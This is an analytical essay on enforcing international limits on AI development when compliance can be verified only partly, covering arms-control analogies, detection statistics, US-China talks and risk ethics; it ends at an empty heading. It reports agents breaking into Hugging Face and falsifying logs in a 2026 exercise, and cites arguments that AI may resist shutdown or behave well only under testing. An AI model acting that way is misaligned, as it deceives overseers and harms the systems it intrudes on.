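# Enforcing international norms on AI development when compliance cannot be fully verified

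## What states and AI companies are asked to restrain, and what binds states now

International norms on AI development are shared rules under which states, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems, would avoid certain work or do it only with precautions. Proposals range from a cap on the computing power used for a single system to a ban on machines that surpass people at nearly every mental task. Compliance is hard to verify because AI development takes place indoors, on chips that serve many other purposes, and produces software, which is easy to copy and hide. No known method can show that every party is keeping to a limit. Both politics and moral philosophy bear on whether a norm can hold under those conditions, and why a state should keep it when it could get away with breaking it.

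One reason for restraint is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot readily stop it. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists AI-assisted bioweapons and the hacking of infrastructure among the risks that worry both Washington and Beijing. The rivalry between the two is also a danger. According to the defence journal War on the Rocks, they came close to war in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, over false intelligence that an AI system had produced. A country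 that restrains itself alone loses ground to its rivals and does little to reduce these risks, because the rivals' systems can still escape, help a terrorist or set off a false alarm. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and a government that believes this will want the other side to stop first, or at least at the same time.

### The basic terms

Two countries that fish the same sea can illustrate the terms used here. A norm is a rule of conduct that parties expect each other to follow, whether or not it is written into law, such as crews from both countries staying away from the spawning grounds in spring. An agreement is a norm in terms that named parties have accepted, in a form ranging from a political declaration to a binding treaty. In this example, the two governments sign a quota of 10,000 tonnes each. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party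 is keeping to the agreement, for instance by weighing the catch in port. Enforcement is any measure that penalizes a violation or corrects it. A court may fine the skipper, and the neighbouring country may respond to overfishing with sanctions or by abandoning its own quota. Abandoning the quota matters a good deal between states because there is seldom a court that can enforce a penalty against a powerful government.

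For AI, the quantity to measure is usually compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run AI systems. Engineers often count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the order of magnitude of a modern data-centre chip, performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ in a hundred days. Ten thousand such chips perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵, or somewhat less in practice, since chips are idle part of the time while data arrives.

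Training makes or improves a model. A company feeds a network a huge amount of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts the text well. Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot translates a letter. Much of the same hardware can do both.

### Two ways to justify a norm

Suppose a state has signed a cap on training but owns a data centre that no satellite or informant has found. If it could finish a forbidden training run there undetected, what reason would it have to comply with the cap?

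A consequentialist justification holds that a norm is right because adopting it leads to better expected results than not adopting it. On this view, a state considering a secret training run must weigh the possible harm even if it expects to escape a penalty, since a system that escapes control does the same damage whether or not inspectors knew of it. The secret may also come out, and then the other parties will start racing again. But officials might honestly conclude that the run would do more good than harm, perhaps because they trust themselves with the result more than they trust their rivals, and could then justify breaking the norm on consequentialist grounds. A defender of the norm can reply that officials in every state would reach the same conclusion about themselves, so a rule that allowed this exception would protect nobody.

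A duty-based justification holds that a norm is right because the conduct it forbids wrongs someone, breaks a promise or is unfair, whatever the overall consequences. A state that secretly conducts a training run it promised to forgo breaks its word to states that halted their own runs in reliance on that promise, and exposes people to a danger they never accepted. These wrongs occur even if nobody discovers the run. The view runs into difficulty when a state suspects its partners of hiding data centres, because that state will ask whether its own promise still holds.

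### The kinds of limit

Proposals for restraint fall into five broad types, which differ in how much AI development they still allow and in what a violator would have to hide.

| Limit | What the parties accept | What a breach could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | No model takes more than a stated amount of compute to train | A company splits one large run across several sites and reports each part as a separate project |
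| Pause | Training of more capable models stops for a set period, or until some condition holds | A laboratory carries on under another project's name |
| Ban on certain research | Nobody works on named techniques, such as AI that designs its own successors | A small team tries out the technique on modest hardware |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody builds a system that outperforms people at nearly every mental task | A developer keeps improving a system that is already close |
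| Required safeguard | Development continues, with a duty such as outside testing before release | A company skips the tests, or tunes the model to pass them |

A cap is the easiest restraint to express in numbers. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would end a training run on the ten thousand chips described above in less than twelve days. A thousand chips would reach the same total in about 116 days, so training more slowly does not let a party use more compute. Caps and pauses are both meant for pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. A ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent AI from reaching a certain level at all, and it works only if someone can identify that level in advance.

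Politicians sometimes conflate these types of commitment. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November 2026 in which he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, as VOA reports. These are separate commitments, since a state could accept a year-long pause without ever accepting a ban. In the passages that VOA quotes, Wang asked researchers to leave their "default path" but did not ask for a pause or a ban.

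Required safeguards are the restraint closest to what governments already discuss. A June 2026 US executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, so agencies can test them for dangerous cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the commentator Gilad Abiri suggests that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

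In US government texts, "super intelligence", or "SI", now means AI in general, including systems that exist today, whereas people who want to ban superintelligence mean a future system far beyond human ability. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House announced in September 2026 that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use the term in place of "AI". China's foreign ministry went less far, saying that it "respects the US side's wording" in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries is not a negotiation about a ban on superintelligence.

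### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The Asia Society analysis attributes this to the talks being run by generalist diplomats and security officials, without institutions that had both technical knowledge of the most advanced models and authority over them.

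A new attempt grew out of trade negotiations. According to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two countries held their "first dialogue" on AI in September 2026 during a round of economic and trade consultations. The ministry's count excludes the earlier talks in Geneva. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September talks. At the Washington summit that ended on 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed on a standing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and the White House fact sheet agree on both points apart from the name.

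The White House text gives no starting date for the channel, and it leaves unclear which incidents would justify a message and what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. He said each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

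Some on the Chinese side want more than a telephone line. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account of China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. It calls for common AI risk levels, notification deadlines and a rule for what happens when a party fails to notify. A penalty for failing to notify would be a first enforcement measure, but neither government has announced one.

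Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the time of the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover even a drone's choice of target, while the second might cover only the order that opens a campaign.

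VOA reports that no written statement after the talks contained the understanding. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could simply approve the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2024 Lima affirmation was much narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but it at least specified which decision humans must make. The evidence for the wider 2026 promise is one American official's account and a general Chinese phrase that is compatible with it.

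At the September summit, the two sides also promised a further round of the dialogue, "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the 27th, and on 24 November Caixin still described the talks as due that month. It remains unclear whether the delegations met and, if they did, what they agreed.

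### Why these steps are not arms control

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what a party may build. Arms control sets limits, for example on the number of missiles or on a whole class of weapon. It usually includes verification, although the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. War on the Rocks classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures because they would not restrain AI innovation in either country or shift the balance of power between them, and they include neither verification nor enforcement. Either country may still train a model of any size under their terms.

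The Shenzhen understanding is harder to classify. By the definitions above, it may be a norm, but it is barely an agreement. Unlike a hotline, it restricts conduct. But it covers the use of AI in war, not its development, and it has no published terms against which anyone could judge a breach.

Modest measures like these have been useful before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries agreed to create permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which since 2013 have also handled cyber crises. An AI channel could serve a similar purpose. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how, if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, Beijing or Washington would convince the other that no deliberate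 attack was under way. A message through a known channel would be a start, though the recipient would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Such measures are weak because a party can leave them with few consequences. Russia announced in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement for military transparency. War on the Rocks argues that even this kind of departure has some value, because a break with expected behaviour can give early warning. That warning is useful, but it does not restrain the party that leaves.

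Few observers expect the two governments to go much further soon. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". War on the Rocks cites the expiry in February 2026 of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the difficulty of detecting cheating in a technology with so many civilian uses. Great powers are also reluctant to give up advantages that they cannot yet estimate. The Asia Society analysis adds that even with goodwill, both governments would face a bureaucratic obstacle, because the people who know how to test advanced models mostly lack the authority to regulate them, and the agencies with that authority lack the skill.

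Trump told Fox News in November that he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety and would work together on reasonable ones, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. But VOA quotes him as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

The United States limits China's access to compute through export controls that China has not agreed to. Chinese buyers need licences for Nvidia's H200, the company's most advanced chip available to them. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. China has made no commitments under these controls, and they do not limit what American companies may train.

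## What it means for compliance to be only partly verifiable

If the United States and China accepted a cap on training, each would want evidence that the other was keeping to it. They would have to settle for partial verification, which leaves a real chance of missing a violation or of accusing a party that complied. Arms control has had the same problem. In 1988 US Secretary of State George Shultz defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union while testifying that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check one another's AI work, quotes his testimony.

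### Four sources of doubt

**Undeclared sites.** Inspectors can visit a data centre that a state has declared, but they don't know where to look for one that it has hidden. A state would have to open the whole country to inspection to prove that it has no secret laboratory. Harack and colleagues suggest reducing this uncertainty by counting chips, since a country has a limited number of them. Suppose a country owns a million chips of the kind described earlier, and inspectors can account for 95% of them. At full speed, the missing 50,000 would reach a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two days. They would need more than six years to reach a cap a thousand times higher, so the same count would be much more reassuring under that cap. Both calculations assume that the country isn't making chips in secret.

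Compliance is hard to verify when permitted and forbidden uses of a technology look alike. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers failed to agree on limits for air forces, partly because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes British officials on "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Data centres pose the same problem. Harack and colleagues write that even with good access to data on how the hardware is running, it is very difficult to tell reliably what kind of work it is doing, and this assumes that nobody is trying to hide anything. A developer who wanted to hide a forbidden training run could split it into a thousand small jobs. States could avoid the difficulty by banning the permitted use as well, but they rarely want to give it up. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes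 this as a general dilemma of arms control, in which governments want to curb a costly military competition but keep the civilian benefits of the same technology.

A better training method gives a developer the same capability for less compute. If methods became three times as efficient every year (an invented figure), a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, a ninth as much. A party could then obey a compute cap and still build what the cap was meant to delay. Under a ban on certain research, finding the better method might be the violation, and inspectors would have little equipment to look for. Harack and colleagues consider algorithms, data and people all harder to govern than hardware.

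**Secrets.** Parties will withhold some evidence that they could show. Companies guard their code and their customers' data. Armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all the chips are, because a complete list of sites would help the rival plan an attack. Better access would at least somewhat reduce the other three kinds of doubt, but in this case the party objects to the access itself.

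### Missed violations, false alarms and time

Because of these doubts, monitors can miss a violation or raise a false alarm about a party that complied. If they are quicker to treat odd evidence as suspicious, they will usually miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. Being slower usually has the opposite effect.

The following example is invented. Before looking at any evidence, a government puts the chance that its partner is cheating at 10%. If there is cheating, monitoring raises an alarm 70% of the time. If there is none, it still raises an alarm 10% of the time. In a thousand such cases, the results would on average be these:

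| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cheats | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Partner complies | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Of the 160 alarms, 70 are correct, so the chance of cheating after an alarm is about 44%. Without an alarm it is about 4%, since 30 of those 840 cases are violations. An alarm therefore makes cheating more than four times as likely as it seemed before, but the partner is still more likely to be complying than cheating. False alarms outnumber correct ones because compliance is much more common than cheating.

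If a government initially puts the chance of cheating at 10%, and its monitoring has a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, an alarm would raise its estimate to 44%. With a 95% detection rate, the estimate after an alarm would be only slightly higher, at 51%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1%, with detection still at 70%, would bring it to 89%. The starting estimate also matters. After the original alarm, a friendly government that began at 1% would put the chance of cheating at only 7%, while a hostile one that began at 50% would put it at 88%. Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same satellite picture and still disagree about whether anyone has cheated.

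A second check can resolve much of this uncertainty. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, two alarms in a row raise the 44% to about 84%. The same roof can cause the same error in images from two satellites, so a site visit is a better second check than another image. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that nuclear inspectors work in roughly this order. They use cheap methods with many false alarms to pick out suspect sites, then examine those sites with more expensive, more reliable methods.

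Detection must also be timely, meaning early enough for the other parties to act. A breakout is a secret advance past an agreed limit, large enough to change the balance between the parties. The response window runs from the start of a breakout until the others can no longer counter it. Suppose monitoring has a 30% chance each year of detecting a secret programme, independently of the other years. The chance of missing it for five years in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of detecting it within five years is about 83%. If the response window is only one year, the chance of detecting it in time is 30%.

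The yearly chance of discovering a violation overstates the chance of discovering it in time, because governments need time to respond. If they take six months to agree on what to do, only a discovery in the first six months lets them act within the year, and the chance of that is about 16%. A training run of a hundred days would have about a 9% chance of being discovered before it finished, assuming the yearly risk is spread evenly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not build them, accounts for timing in its inspection schedule. According to Baker, it typically inspects material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn that material into a weapon. Critics say that modern enrichment equipment has made those intervals too long.

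### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

During the Cold War, the United States gave two official answers to the question of how much certainty about compliance is enough. The first US-Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on national technical means, which are a state's own ways of watching another from outside, such as satellites. The Soviet Union had refused inspections for fear of espionage, so the negotiators set limits on things that satellites could see. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, explains that the treaties counted launchers because nobody could verify the number of warheads without going on site. According to a declassified document from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, the verification measures of 1972 and 1974 were "deemed adequate" based on experience from the late 1960s.

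"Adequate" verification meant that small violations could go unnoticed. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, traced the idea to a military doctrine of the 1960s and 1970s. When both sides already had enormous arsenals, a few extra missiles made no real difference, so neither side needed to be sure of detecting them.

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which it considered stricter and which put more weight on inspections. To Paul Nitze, a US negotiator in the 1980s whom New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes, this meant that if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. James Baker, a later Secretary of State, added that verification should also reveal patterns of small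 violations that posed no immediate risk.

Nitze's test is close to the one SIPRI drew from almost forty years of arms control, which was to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The dispute was over what counted as significant. SIPRI linked the stricter American language to a belief that even a marginal lead was worth having, and observed that people often argue about verification when they actually disagree about whether to have arms control at all.

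Each superpower collected its own data and decided for itself whether the other was complying, according to UNIDIR (2019), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. They took their questions to joint consultative bodies, which could not rule on disputes or enforce penalties. A US government could also sign an agreement it could not verify effectively. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advised officials in that position to admit it, and to go ahead if they still judged the agreement to be in the national interest.

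Neither standard sets a fixed detection rate for AI, because the rate needed depends on what a violator would gain. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since one hidden bomb matters much more when the other side has none. By the same reasoning, slightly exceeding a training cap might be tolerable, while a ban on superintelligence would leave almost no room for a missed violation. Monitoring with a 30% chance of detecting a violation each year could be enough for a cap that takes a decade to exploit, but plainly not if a violator could build superintelligence within a year.

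### What nuclear inspections suggest for AI

Baker, who did most of the research on contract with OpenAI's policy team, reviewed three groups of nuclear agreements: those against the spread of weapons, the US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits, and the bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but few states are known to have seriously tested those systems, and a violation that stayed secret would not appear in the record.

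The older IAEA system did worse. It concentrated on declared nuclear material and failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The world learned how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear weapon only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War.

Governments then drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors access to almost any location in a country. Inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force had undeclared nuclear activity. At declared sites, by contrast, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. A high detection rate at declared sites is therefore weak evidence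 that inspectors would find an undeclared one.

Baker is cautiously optimistic, based on this history, about rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. The main obstacles would be secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, and states overcame obstacles of similar size in the nuclear case. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is arguably more sensitive information than the address of a data centre. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA budgeted about $150 million for those safeguards in 2022.

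Baker says this conclusion depends on two preparations. Engineers would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them. Governments would also need to set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers that they could extend later. IAEA safeguards, for example, first covered research reactors and then all declared nuclear facilities. Inspectors began looking for secret facilities only after they had missed Iraq's weapons program. The superpowers likewise accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range missiles, which mattered more to their security.

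The comparison has limits because uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track, while algorithms can be sent by email. Baker therefore confines the argument to large-scale computing and leaves out advances that come mainly from ideas or data. Harack and colleagues make the more pessimistic assumption that a developer can spread a large training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, inspectors would need to cover far more sites than if large training runs required a few giant data centres.

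### When openness is itself a danger

Coe and Vaynman argue that a state that intends to comply may still refuse to prove it, because the openness required can expose the state to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles may learn how to destroy the base. An agreement therefore has to provide enough transparency to satisfy the inspecting state without leaving the inspected state too vulnerable.

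In one model, a state may arm in secret while another watches, with some chance of detecting the arming in any given period. If that chance is below a minimum, cheating is too tempting for the watching state to trust an agreement. Where inspections reveal militarily useful secrets, there is also a maximum, above which the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. The two states can agree without inspections if satellites and spies already provide the minimum chance of detection. Otherwise, they need inspections that raise it to between the minimum and the maximum. No agreement is possible if the minimum is above the maximum. For example, a hypothetical government might need a 60% chance of catching its rival, when any inspection that gave it more than a 40% chance would reveal enough to make an attack attractive.

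The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating rises when cheating would bring a large gain quickly, or when forbidden work resembles permitted work. The maximum monitoring a state will accept falls when the inspected site also holds other secrets. Coe and Vaynman get the same main results in a version of their model where both states can arm.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if openness carried no danger, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never need to be perfect. Both sides would save the cost of an arms race and lose nothing by letting inspectors in. But this result assumes that enough access would always reveal cheating, which is more plausible for missiles than for a training method that a researcher has memorised. The basic model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would change little, but that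 deals become harder to sustain as the number rises, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is a stark example of how obstruction of inspectors can be misread. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had been responsible for hiding weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits. Senior American officials wrongly took this as a sign of hidden weapons, and their mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

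The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s show how changing the method of inspection can save an agreement. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower checks. At one Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

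The trade-off probably doesn't explain every success or failure. In a later book, Vaynman emphasises domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings may respond to the resulting uncertainty by making a lightly monitored agreement, while those that expected deception may risk one with intensive verification.

Like the missile sensor, privacy-preserving checks for AI are meant to answer the inspector's question and reveal nothing else. In Harack and colleagues' version, a state runs its AI work in its own data centre, which also produces coded records that would expose any later change to the data. A neutral data centre, whose equipment both sides have examined, then tests the original data against the agreed rules, reports the result and deletes the data. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would allow a higher chance of detection without making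 the inspected state less safe. Harack and colleagues think such a system could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort, but that what is installed today would not be enough.

Both sides would have to trust the neutral site, and they might hesitate given Iraq's experience with infiltrated inspectors. The method also covers only the computers that a state has connected to it, so it would not detect a hidden data centre. On its own, it also cannot verify the work of AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, as many agents now do.

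## The consequentialist case for a norm that some may break

A government can expect some cheating to go unnoticed and still have good reason to sign an agreement. The consequentialist argument for an imperfectly verified norm has four premises:

1. AI development on its present course carries a serious expected harm, meaning the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability.
2. Joint restraint by the leading developers would reduce that harm by more than the restraint costs.
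3. A norm can bring about joint restraint.
4. Undetected cheating would not cancel the gain.

### How large a risk is tolerable

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that machines could be built that are far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, perhaps within years. Unless developers give such a machine goals that suit people, it may pursue other goals at people's expense. Almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off.

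Nobody can measure the probability of such a disaster, and a critic may object that the argument relies on the disaster's size. If a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, releasing it kills 8,000 people on average. Häggström thinks this figure deserves serious weight, but he does not conclude from it alone that the release would be wrong. Decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, as in Pascal's wager, where a slim chance of an infinite reward outweighs every worldly interest.

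Counting future generations makes the difficulty worse. With the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth, the same one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Some of his estimates for a future in space are so large that even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. Taken literally, that would make even everyday actions such as crossing a street hard to justify. Häggström considers future generations a side issue, since the people alive today are at risk.

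Häggström's main reply is that the probability isn't tiny. He puts the current risk in double-digit percentages and cites a range of 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. At 10%, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, and the puzzle about tiny probabilities doesn't apply. These percentages are personal judgements. Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model, but he doubts that their present tests can show this, partly because a capable model might behave well only during testing.

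In his 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström reads this more broadly, as the risk of extinction below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published a few weeks after the first post, Aaronson distinguished the risk he would accept from the risk he expected. He gave a probability of about 2% that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

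A 2% limit on extinction risk gives little protection if developers apply it to each release separately. A company that accepts the risk for GPT-5 would presumably accept it again for GPT-6, as Häggström points out, and its competitors would do the same. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving ten releases is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and the chance of surviving 35 is about 49%. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

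The releases may not be independent. If the 2% mostly reflects doubt about whether this kind of AI is dangerous at all, each harmless release is some evidence that the next will be harmless, and the total risk grows more slowly. That evidence is weaker when each model is more capable than the last. Either way, one company can limit only its own share of the total risk, while a norm could cover every developer.

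### What restraint costs

Restraining AI development might prevent AI from averting other disasters. Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even without AI, from causes such as nuclear war or climate change, and he wanted to see whether AI could help. He pointed to the campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s who, in his view, drove up its cost and left the world more dependent on fossil fuels.

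The strength of this objection depends on how long the restraint lasts. Suppose other dangers carry a 10% risk of catastrophe over a century, spread evenly, and advanced AI would remove all of it. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is generous to AI. A two-year pause would then add about 0.2 percentage points of risk. If developers used those two years to reduce the risk from AI from 10% to 2%, the pause would be well worth it. Replacing the pause with a permanent ban would remove the remaining 2 points of risk from AI, but it would add nearly 10 points of risk from the other dangers. Temporary restraint is therefore easier to defend on these grounds than a permanent ban, unless AI would do much less against other dangers than its supporters hope.

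A country could also lose time by holding back. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States might lose little or none. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might be just as fast overall. Companies could also keep selling their existing models while they slowed research. This argument is plausible for a modest slowdown, but much less so for a pause of several years.

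### Getting both sides to stop

A norm cannot produce joint restraint if a major power refuses to join. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so he says the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade. The threat might get China to sign, but signing under threat may also give it more reason to cheat later.

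American reluctance may be just as large an obstacle. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. When Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks misleading evidence feeds much of the anxiety. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its AI companies are short of advanced chips, which extra power cannot replace.

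Häggström suspects that some developers think someone else will build the technology if they don't. He compares this to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. He also doubts that Chinese leaders are more eager than American ones to destroy the world. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a norm could help by letting each side stop on condition that the other does. But two governments that want to avoid a catastrophe may still disagree about how likely it is.

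### If only one side slows down

In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk questioned whether Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed if American ones slowed. Opponents of restraint often assume they would, and argue that restraint therefore achieves nothing unless everybody joins. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American work. They learn largely through distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. They can also buy training data once it gets cheaper, use published methods or steal secrets.

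The estimate of the present lag relies on the research institute Epoch AI, which found an average of seven months and a range of four to 14. To estimate the lag without American help, ChinaTalk starts with figures from IFP, an American think tank. Leading US developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

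If this is right, an American slowdown would also slow China. If US companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the US lead, but according to ChinaTalk they probably would not eliminate it.

One objection is that Chinese companies could advance through their own innovation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* notes that much of their progress is homegrown and that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. But it also cites an estimate by the analyst Saif Khan that China's lag could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more chips can run more experiments, and that Chinese efficiency gains also spread to American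 companies. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks copying competitors can close the gap but will make it hard to overtake them.

The evidence behind these numbers is thin. IFP had few experiments from which to estimate the effect of distillation. Public release dates don't show how long American companies withhold their best models, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a lag in months usually measures how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present ability has to be forecast, so a lag of 13 months does not mean that the United States could safely stop for 13 months.

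American companies are also trying to end distillation. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that, on early evidence, distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says China's lag could grow to about nine months as a result. A longer lag would give the United States more room to slow down alone, but an American slowdown would do less to slow Chinese companies if they can no longer learn from American models.

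David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, draws the opposite conclusion from a short lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him saying that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". A short lead is a reason to limit a one-sided slowdown, but it does not show that the slowdown would achieve nothing. A country that slows down also reduces the risk from its own systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, for example, ran on an American company's models.

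### How much cheating is too much

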